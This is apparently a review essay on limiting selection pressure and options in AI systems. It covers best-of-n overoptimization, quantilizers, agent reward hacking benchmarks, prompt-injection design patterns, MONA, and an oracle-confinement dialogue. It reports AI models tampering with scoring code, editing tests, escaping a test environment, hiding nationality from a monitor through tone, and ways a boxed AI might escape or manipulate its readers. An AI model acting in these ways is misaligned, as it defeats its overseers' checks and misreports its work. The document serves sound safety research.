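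How the reward model ranks harmful answers matters as much as how rare they are. If it scores them no differently from the rest, the chance of returning a harmful answer stays at one in 10,000 however many answers the program draws. If it always ranks them last, the program returns one only when every answer it drew is harmful, and with two draws the chance of that is one in 100 million.

The last column of the table measures selection pressure, which is how strongly the program favours high-scoring answers over typical ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. It is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution, averaged over the answers the program returns.

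To find the divergence for best-of-*n*, rank all possible answers by score, and let *u* be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given answer. Selection makes an answer at rank *u* about *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln *u* over the returned answers is −1/*n*, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this as an upper bound, because a real model may write the same answer more than once, which weakens the selection. The ratio is never more than *n*, but most of the change happens near the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, about half of what the program returns comes from the top 1% of what the model writes.

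### When higher scores come with worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the real quality of the chosen answer changes as *n* grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then used a small model to pick the best of *n* answers and checked that answer's gold score.

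The small model's score kept rising as *n* grew, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers call this overoptimization. They fitted the average gold score, counted from zero for a single answer, with the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the divergence. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

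With illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, or about 147 answers. It would be 0.90 with 16 answers, 1.00 at the peak and 0.81 with 10,000. The decline is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, and it would take about 24 million answers to lose the whole improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers and tested it on up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it still fitted well. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and reward models trained on more data also did better. Using a larger language model to write the answers barely changed the position of the peak.

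Their results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what the reward model was rewarding:

| Answers drawn | Winning answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a description of its winds | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole, with an explanation of its purpose | 0.90 | 0.27 |
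| 30,000 | A pothole, with an account of the damage it does | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The program found the right answer with ten draws, then replaced it with a longer, more confident answer that made no sense. The gold model also preferred the pothole answer to the sponge answer, so it is a doubtful substitute for a human judge. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so it does not detect errors they share.

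### Why the kind of error matters

When the route planner's errors about equally good routes followed a bell curve, having more routes did little harm. Gao and colleagues explain that such errors can't make quality peak and then fall. If the errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, picking the highest score selects partly for luck and partly for real quality, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the score.

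Gui and colleagues work out what happens with other kinds of error, provided that quality has an upper and a lower limit. A very high score can come from an excellent answer or from a very large error by the reward model. With bell-curve errors, very large errors are so rare that an excellent answer is still the likelier explanation, and quality rises towards its maximum. If large errors are somewhat more common, quality levels off. If they are much more common, or "heavy-tailed", an extreme score is almost certainly an error, and average quality falls back to that of a single random answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* had earlier found the same danger in training, where heavy-tailed errors can let a model earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before.

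The quality of the chosen answer can fall below that of a single random answer only if the reward model's errors are related to the answers' quality. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen even with bell-curve errors if the errors are largest for the worst answers. In the airport example, the planner likewise made its largest error about its worst option, the pedestrian street.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as *n* grows, average quality under best-of-*n* keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, a developer who can measure it over enough answers needs to find only one peak. But Gui and colleagues warn that a test with a fixed pool of answers can't rule out a decline at a larger *n*, because its cause may lie in a part of the ranking that the test didn't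 cover.

### How common is the problem in 2026?

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing short programs. These failures were serious. In one of the six, choosing the best of 32 programs instead of taking a single one lowered the share of correct results by 17 percentage points. Nemotron-340B, a very large reward model, lowered it by nearly 8 points.

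Choosing from more answers can lead to worse choices. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers from a small language model to each maths or reasoning question. When an ordinary reward model chose among them, accuracy on school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers.

Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals, using only typical answers to school maths problems. It predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so a larger error indicates a more unusual answer. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. The table shows accuracy at the best *n* and at 512 answers.

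| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical-looking answer. This suggests that the reward model was of little use there and that much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers. Picking typical answers works well for school maths, where a typical solution is usually right. It would probably work less well for an unsolved problem, because the answer we want may look just as strange as the bad ones.

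Other methods weaken the selection. In soft best-of-*n*, the program picks one of the *n* answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. Khalaf and colleagues also propose varying *n* at random, and they present an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the best setting for each method. In one test, they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. When *n* was about 50 or more, soft selection with a well-chosen λ improved average quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-*n*. However, HedgeTune needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known, and a modest sample may contain no examples of a very rare harm.

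In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often the chosen answer would beat another in a direct comparison. Best-of-*n* is still open to reward hacking by this measure, but they describe a simple variant that provably removes the problem.

How many answers a developer can usefully choose from with a reward model depends on the model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of labelled pairs, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of ln *M* or of the divergence, whichever is smaller. The experiments fitted the prediction about *M* well. Going from a thousand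 labelled pairs to a million would therefore raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The theory also implies that a developer choosing *n* should let the divergence grow with ln *M*. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is about ln *n* − 1, so a developer with ten times as many labels can draw roughly ten times as many answers.

### Robots that choose among movements

The same selection method can have physical consequences. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulation predicted the result of each sequence, scored it for progress and safety, and passed the best one to the arm. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulation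 that did the scoring.

One test shifted the predicted positions of objects by random amounts, typically about 10 centimetres, and let the program choose only among movements that the simulation predicted to be safe. The program picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it chose from the first five candidates, and in 161 when it chose from all 75 in the same situations. A stricter safety filter based on the same simulation couldn't have caught these movements, because the simulation had predicted no problem with them.

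Still, selection did more good than harm overall. Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, or to 4.5% with an accurate simulation. The worst results come from tasks the researchers chose because they showed the problem clearly. In one, where the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from four runs in ten with 5 candidates to eight in ten with 50. Soft selection helped modestly. With one type of error, it cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%.

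### Sampling from the top instead of taking the top

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, a selector with a built-in limit on selection pressure (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It needs a base distribution that we have some reason to trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random according to their weights. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

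The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *H*(*a*) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it picks each of them with probability *P*(*a*)/*q*. It never picks any of the others. Its expected harm is therefore

(1/*q*) × the sum of *P*(*a*)*H*(*a*) over the actions it keeps,

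which is at most 1/*q* times the same sum over all actions. That second sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times as harmful, on average, as the base, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the limit holds even if the score is badly wrong.

Best-of-*n* returns one of the *n* answers it drew, so the harm from that answer can't exceed the total harm of all *n*. Its expected harm is therefore at most *n* times the expected harm of a single drawn answer. Drawing 100 answers gives the same guarantee as quantilizing with *q* = 0.01.

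Under the same guarantee, the average pick of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 scores higher than 99.5% of the base distribution, compared with about 99.0% for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm can get a higher expected score.

A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 answers and returning one of the top 100 at random. If one in 10,000 answers is harmful, and harmful answers always score highest, the pool will contain one harmful answer on average, and the program will return it about 1% of the time. Ordinary best-of-*n*, also drawing 10,000 answers, returns a harmful one 63% of the time. Both programs draw the same number of answers from the same range and use the same scores, so the difference in risk comes only from how strongly they select for high scores.

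### What a quantilizer cannot do

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If one action in 100 under the base is disastrous and scores well, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may pick a disaster every time. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives the usual argument for using human behaviour as the base. People who design a score may forget to penalise some failures, but they are unlikely to overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for everyday tasks but is less reassuring when a machine can do in an hour what would take a person years.

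Expected harm also includes rare catastrophes. Suppose the base has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone each time someone uses it. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths per use. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is still guaranteed to stay within its limit, but that limit is 800 expected deaths per use, which few people would accept.

The protection a quantilizer offers gets much weaker when choices build on each other. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, each choice can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence of ten can be up to ten billion times as likely. A plan that people would almost never follow from start to finish may become quite probable. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

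Reducing the pressure also reduces what the system can achieve. At *q* = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base. No action, good or bad, can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base. If one plan in a million from the base would cure cancer, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 returns such a plan at most once in 10,000 tries on average. Finding one reliably requires a *q* of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows up to a million times the base's expected harm.

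MIRI gives two examples of what a quantilizer should avoid: reducing cancer deaths by making some other fatal disease more common, and handing the task to a system that maximizes the score without limit. Both may score well, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose either if people hardly ever do such things. The second example is less convincing now that many people hand whole tasks to AI agents, because a base distribution that imitates people may no longer give such delegation a low probability.

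### Why the number of possible answers matters so little

None of these formulas contains the size of the candidate space. Doubling the maximum length of an answer roughly squares the number of possible texts, but the risk stays about the same if the model keeps writing the same sorts of answer. A change in the base distribution can matter far more. If harmful answers go from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance that the best of 100 is harmful rises from 1% to 63%, again assuming that harmful answers score highest. The model that wrote 99 harmless plans out of 100 for curing cancer has the higher of these rates, so the fact that most of its plans are harmless would offer little protection against heavy selection.

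Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about agents in general. In their model the agent has a vast number of possible strategies, yet random or simple behaviour is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. An untrained robot, for example, falls over whatever its options are. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect score does worse than one that knows nothing, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they value. They also prove that, for some imperfect score, an agent can do better than the one that knows nothing if it optimizes only to a limited degree and stays near a harmless starting point. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. They relax this only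 by grouping similar outcomes together, so designers may well need to supply less information than the theorem implies.

The limits on best-of-*n* also depend on the base distribution staying fixed. Developers often change that distribution by training the model to produce high-scoring answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence from the base distribution of only about 10 nats. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a similar improvement in score, although quality peaked at a somewhat higher level than with best-of-*n*. After such training, an answer that the original model would almost never have written may be the usual one.

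A domain restriction gives forbidden options a weight of exactly zero, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves. Zero multiplied by any *n* is still zero, so selection can never produce those options. A language model without such a filter gives almost every text some small probability. If a program draws a few dozen answers, a harmful text with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear in any single use, but months of training that rewards that text could make it common.

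## Software agents with wide and narrow permissions

A software agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands and using tools. Its permissions determine which commands, files and tools it can use, and designers usually use them to give an option a probability of zero. A chess program can be limited to legal moves without becoming less useful, but a programming assistant needs files and a command line to do its job, and it can misuse both. The most informative experiments therefore measure useful work as well as misbehaviour.

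### Finer control of a simulated car

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small neural networks as agents in four simulations. They trained each agent on a "proxy" reward that differed from the true reward, the result they wanted.

| Simulation | What the agent controls | A flaw in one of the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | The acceleration of one or more cars | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys |
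| COVID policy | Whether to tighten, loosen or keep social distancing rules | Ignores political cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Eighteen moves and shots | Gives too little weight to smooth flying |
| Diabetes treatment | An insulin dose every five minutes | Counts health risk but not the patient's costs |

Five of the nine proxies tested led to a fall in true reward as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden.

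One test varied the range of actions directly by rounding a car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step gave the agent more accelerations to choose from. The extra options lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

In one traffic simulation, larger networks scored higher than smaller ones but produced worse results, even though both could take the same actions. The networks controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. Small networks learnt to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learnt to stop the car before it joined, a strategy the small networks didn't find. Stopping scores well when it raises the average speed. Suppose that 20 cars average 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 19 might drive at 22, which raises the average to 20.9 even though the stopped car never reaches its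 destination.

The COVID agent had only three actions, and its true reward still fell as the network grew. Larger networks tightened restrictions before infections were visible. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would probably have been very unpopular. A short list of actions limits what an agent can do on any one day, but it doesn't correct a flawed score, and a long series of permitted actions can still produce an unwanted policy.

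Designers may not notice such a flaw in advance. In most of these cases, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across ordinary runs, but optimizing the proxy still reduced the true reward.

### When the agent can see the scoring code

Language-model agents have far more options than a simulated car, and some agents can change how their work is scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave such agents programming and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time.

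Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

METR suggests that the model's ability to see the scoring code may explain part of this gap. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to its tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

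Instructions did very little to stop o3 from cheating on one task. METR added various requests, such as not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way, and ran o3 20 times with each, but it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Misunderstanding the user's intentions doesn't seem to explain the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted those intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

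METR would rather fix the loophole in the scoring code than penalize the model for using it. Training can penalize only the cheating that somebody detects, so it may teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Fixing the loophole removes the option even if nobody would have caught the model using it. But it doesn't fix other loopholes or make the model less likely to look for them.

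### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks that come with tests (short programs that check whether the code works) and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

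The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version they changed a single expected result, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On 349 tasks drawn from real bugs in open-source software, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one-off tasks and 54% of conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated in about half of the conflicting tasks. On one-off versions of contest puzzles, where the agent had a simple way to submit code and no other tools, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time.

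They then varied what the agents could do with the tests, and measured success on the original, solvable tasks as well.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change | About half of conflicting tasks for the models above | The standard for comparison |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as good |
| None | Near zero | Worse |

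Making the tests read-only is usually the better choice, because honest programmers rarely need to rewrite tests to fix a bug. But it only prevents cheating by editing the tests. An agent can also write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result, create an object that counts as equal to anything, or count how often the test calls a function and change the answer on the second call. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all these methods, so read-only tests restrain Claude models much more.

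Hiding the tests stops nearly all of this cheating, because an agent can't fake an expected result it can't see. It also reduces honest success, probably because tests show a programmer what the code should do.

Zhong and colleagues also let the agents report a problem and hand the task to a person. As with the chess hints, this extra option led to better behaviour. GPT-5's rate of cheating on conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly.

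Letting the agents submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed slightly increased both their average success on the original tasks, from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on the conflicting ones, from 33% to 38%.

Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating, but less on realistic work. On contest puzzles with conflicting tests, its cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest. On the real bugs, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. All these rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent cheats when the task is possible.

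### Closing the shortcut and leaving the work alone

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested the more ordinary situation, in which an agent can either do the work or take a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. On one run, o3 looked around the folders, found a file that the grading program used, and copied the answers from it in two steps. After Thaman hid the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

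Across 13 models, the share of runs in which the agent took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Changes such as removing that folder cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. This is one of the clearest measurements of a restriction that took away almost no capability. The agent lost so little because it had no legitimate use for what Thaman removed, whereas programmers have a legitimate use for tests.

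The result may not carry over to harder work. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. Thaman also used fixed rules to detect shortcuts, and these may miss new kinds.

Developers now also close such shortcuts during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training found the official solutions to programming tasks in the project's Git history, the record of past versions of its code. Others copied a finished version of the program from a leftover folder. The developers deleted these copies and protected the test files.

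Deleting the history is reasonable in a test, but programmers consult it to learn why the code looks as it does. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a compromise. Its developers delete the history when a task doesn't need it. Otherwise, they keep it and check each command before it runs. If they block a command, the agent gets a message saying so and can try another way. They base the blocking rules on cheating they have already observed, so a new way of cheating will probably work until somebody notices it.

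*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes looking for new methods in advance with three language-model agents:

1. A "hacker" tries to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" changes the tests to block whatever the hacker found.
3. A "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes.
4. The loop repeats, so the hacker has to find something new.

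The solver checks that fixes still let correct answers pass, since tests that reject every answer would also stop the hacker. The loop can find only the flaws in the tests that its hacker can find.

OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of its models got out of an isolated test environment and obtained a benchmark's answers from another company. This shows that a restriction holds only if the environment enforces it.

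### Agents that choose a bigger tool than they need

An agent with wide permissions might still use them sparingly. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow powers and three with broader ones. For instance, an agent could answer a question about today's meetings with a tool that only reads the calendar or one that can also open the user's emails and files.

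The researchers gave the agent up to five turns and made the narrow tools sometimes fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted the cases where the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools much more often after narrow ones failed. It started with a broad tool in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. This needn't involve bad intention, since a person whose key sticks might also reach for the master key. But an agent that reads a whole mailbox to find one meeting can do more damage if it makes a mistake or if someone has tricked it.

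*FORTIS* (2026) identifies several reasons for such choices. Models tend to pick tools that require them to fill in fewer details. When a request covers several items, they tend to pick a tool that acts on everything at once instead of using a narrow tool several times. They also pick a broader tool when the narrow one lacks some optional feature.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labeling each tool with its level of privilege reduced premature use of the powerful tools in every model that had a measurable problem, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better still. Yang and colleagues got a large reduction by training models to prefer narrow tools, with little loss of general ability.

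In these tests, a designer could have removed the broad tools, because the narrow ones were always enough. In real work, the designer usually doesn't know in advance which tools a task will need, which is a large part of why agents get wide permissions. A sensible compromise is to start with the narrow tools and require approval for anything broader, though this slows the agent down and works only if the person approving pays attention.

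Narrow tools can be misused too. In one of the eight settings studied by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model's job is to record sales. It can't reach its quota with valid sales alone, but it can log a colleague's sale as its own or accept too large a discount. In another setting, the model only has to answer a multiple-choice question, and the researchers tell it that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. These two settings had some of the highest rates of misbehaviour on average. Removing the sales tool isn't possible, because the model needs it to record honest sales. The tool would have to check each entry, for example by rejecting discounts above the limit.

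### Choosing from a list that people wrote

Agents also misbehave when someone tricks them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection. They recommend building agents that cannot attempt arbitrary tasks, and describe six ways to do so.

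The strictest is the action-selector pattern. For a shop's customer service, it works like this:

1. Designers write a list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or pointing the customer to the password settings.
2. The customer types a request in ordinary language.
3. The model picks an action from the list. Some actions may have blanks for it to fill in.
4. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model never sees the result.

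The model doesn't read the shop's data, so instructions hidden there can't influence it. The worst mistake it can make is to pick the wrong item from a list that people have checked. But the designers have to think of every useful action themselves, and the agent can't help with a request they didn't foresee.

The same paper compares several designs for an assistant that sorts files on a computer. A typical request is to find all PDFs about taxes and move them to one folder.

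| Design | What a malicious file could do | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full command line | Make the agent run any command | Can attempt everything, but may delete files by accident |
| The user approves each command | Hide a harmful command among harmless-looking ones | Tedious, and many users can't judge the commands |
| Fixed list of actions | Nothing, as the model doesn't read files | Loses most of the ability to search by meaning |
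| The agent commits to a list of commands first | Misuse those commands, for example to copy private files | Fails if the next command depends on the last result |
| A separate model reads each file and can give only a few answers | Affect how the assistant treats that one file | Good for tasks that split up file by file |

The separate model in the last design might answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a file is about taxes. A controlling model then moves the files without reading them. This seems the best design for the job because it still uses a model's ability to understand documents but leaves a malicious document almost nothing to influence. But it works only when the task can be divided neatly between the two models.

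In a more flexible pattern, the agent writes a program for the task before it reads anything an attacker could have altered. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and others described in 2025, works this way. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the assistant writes the program for doing so before it reads the schedule.

1. A model that has seen only this request writes a short program.
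2. The program's first line reads the calendar.
3. Its second line passes the entries to another model, which has no tools, to be put in a readable format.
4. Its third line emails the result to the boss's address, which is already written into the program.

A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a step that deletes files or send the schedule to someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from having its actions fixed in advance, because the right actions rarely depend on what the emails say. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use one result to decide that it needs another query. These are judgements about each design, not measured success rates.

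In the action-selector pattern, people write every option in advance, so the limit holds even if the model itself misbehaves. A model that writes its own program can choose among all the programs its tools allow, and could include a harmful step before it reads anything. Fixing the plan early protects the user from outsiders, but protection from the model depends on which tools the program can call.

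### Training that doesn't reward long schemes

Designers can also leave an agent's options alone and change which of them training encourages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. The agent learns to choose each action *i* to maximize

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. An early action that earns nothing by itself may therefore become a habit if it makes cheating possible later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it replaces this sum with

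*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

*A*ᵢ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be before seeing its results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In a simple test, an agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both into the hole. Pushing in one box as intended might take 6 steps and earn 0.94 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both might take 20 steps and earn 1.80. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore teaches the agent to block the camera. With MONA, blocking the camera loses 0.01 at once and earns no approval, so the agent has no reason to learn it, even though it could still make all the same moves.

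The other two experiments used a language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. It scored highly in training, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained under MONA's restriction scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

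In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow gave it only 70% of the time. A monitor limited the model's output by penalising any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learnt to stay within this limit while still conveying nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, then used that difference to make its decisions. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

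The overseer has to judge the plan, not its results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the coded summaries came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, for instance, the model could write code that lists the expected answers. Designers therefore have to divide the work into steps that an overseer can judge well, which may be difficult when nobody understands the work well.

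The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect it to reduce performance and think better monitoring is enough for now. Their example of what MONA might lose is the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer judging it beforehand would probably not have approved it.

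## Oracles that may return only a proof or a choice from a short list

Nobody could tell in advance that AlphaGo's 37th move was good, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, however strange the proof looks. People can therefore accept the conclusion without understanding the argument. This makes a machine that returns only proofs a natural choice for anyone who wants a very capable system with a very narrow range of options.

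In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to go wrong. They assume the machine is far more intelligent than people and that its designers may have got its goals wrong.

### From free answers to a single bit

Bob says that an oracle is only as safe as its goals. If it develops another goal besides answering questions, it can use its answers to pursue that goal. Alice replies that an oracle must still be easier to make safe than a machine that acts in the world. Bob asks how much easier, because the restriction also makes the system less useful. A machine that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other dangerous AIs, at least for a while. An oracle could do the same only if somebody asked it how to build such a machine, and then there would be little point in calling it an oracle.

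Alice then tightens the design step by step.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The computer sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers | It may find a method people haven't thought of, such as sending radio signals with the currents in its own circuits |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers |
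| Nobody tells it about people | It can work out a great deal from its own code |
| It returns only a few bits | It can send more information through the time it takes to answer |
| Its makers control the timing | A few bits can't tell anyone anything interesting |
| It picks the better of two policies for escaping the danger from AI | Nobody can trust the answer |
| It proves theorems that people chose beforehand, and a checker returns 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | This might actually work, but the machine is now useless |

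The theorems in the last row follow from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms (ZF), a short list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics. The machine is therefore called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle.

Some of Bob's objections are stronger than others. Layzell's circuits became radio receivers by accident, so a computer that transmits is not absurd, but influencing events on Earth that way would be a much bigger step. The point about timing follows from simple arithmetic, since if an observer can distinguish 1,000 moments at which the answer might arrive, the choice of moment carries about 10 extra bits.

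### Two policies and one bit

The question about policies has only two candidates, but either could change the whole world. Bob worries that a machine with the wrong goals would pick the policy that helps a hostile AI come to power later. Alice assumes that the machine can't coordinate with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Bob says there is proof that it can, probably meaning theorems about programs that cooperate because each can read the other's code. It is unclear whether real machines could do this. But the machine wouldn't need to coordinate with a future AI if it preferred the world that one of the policies would bring about.

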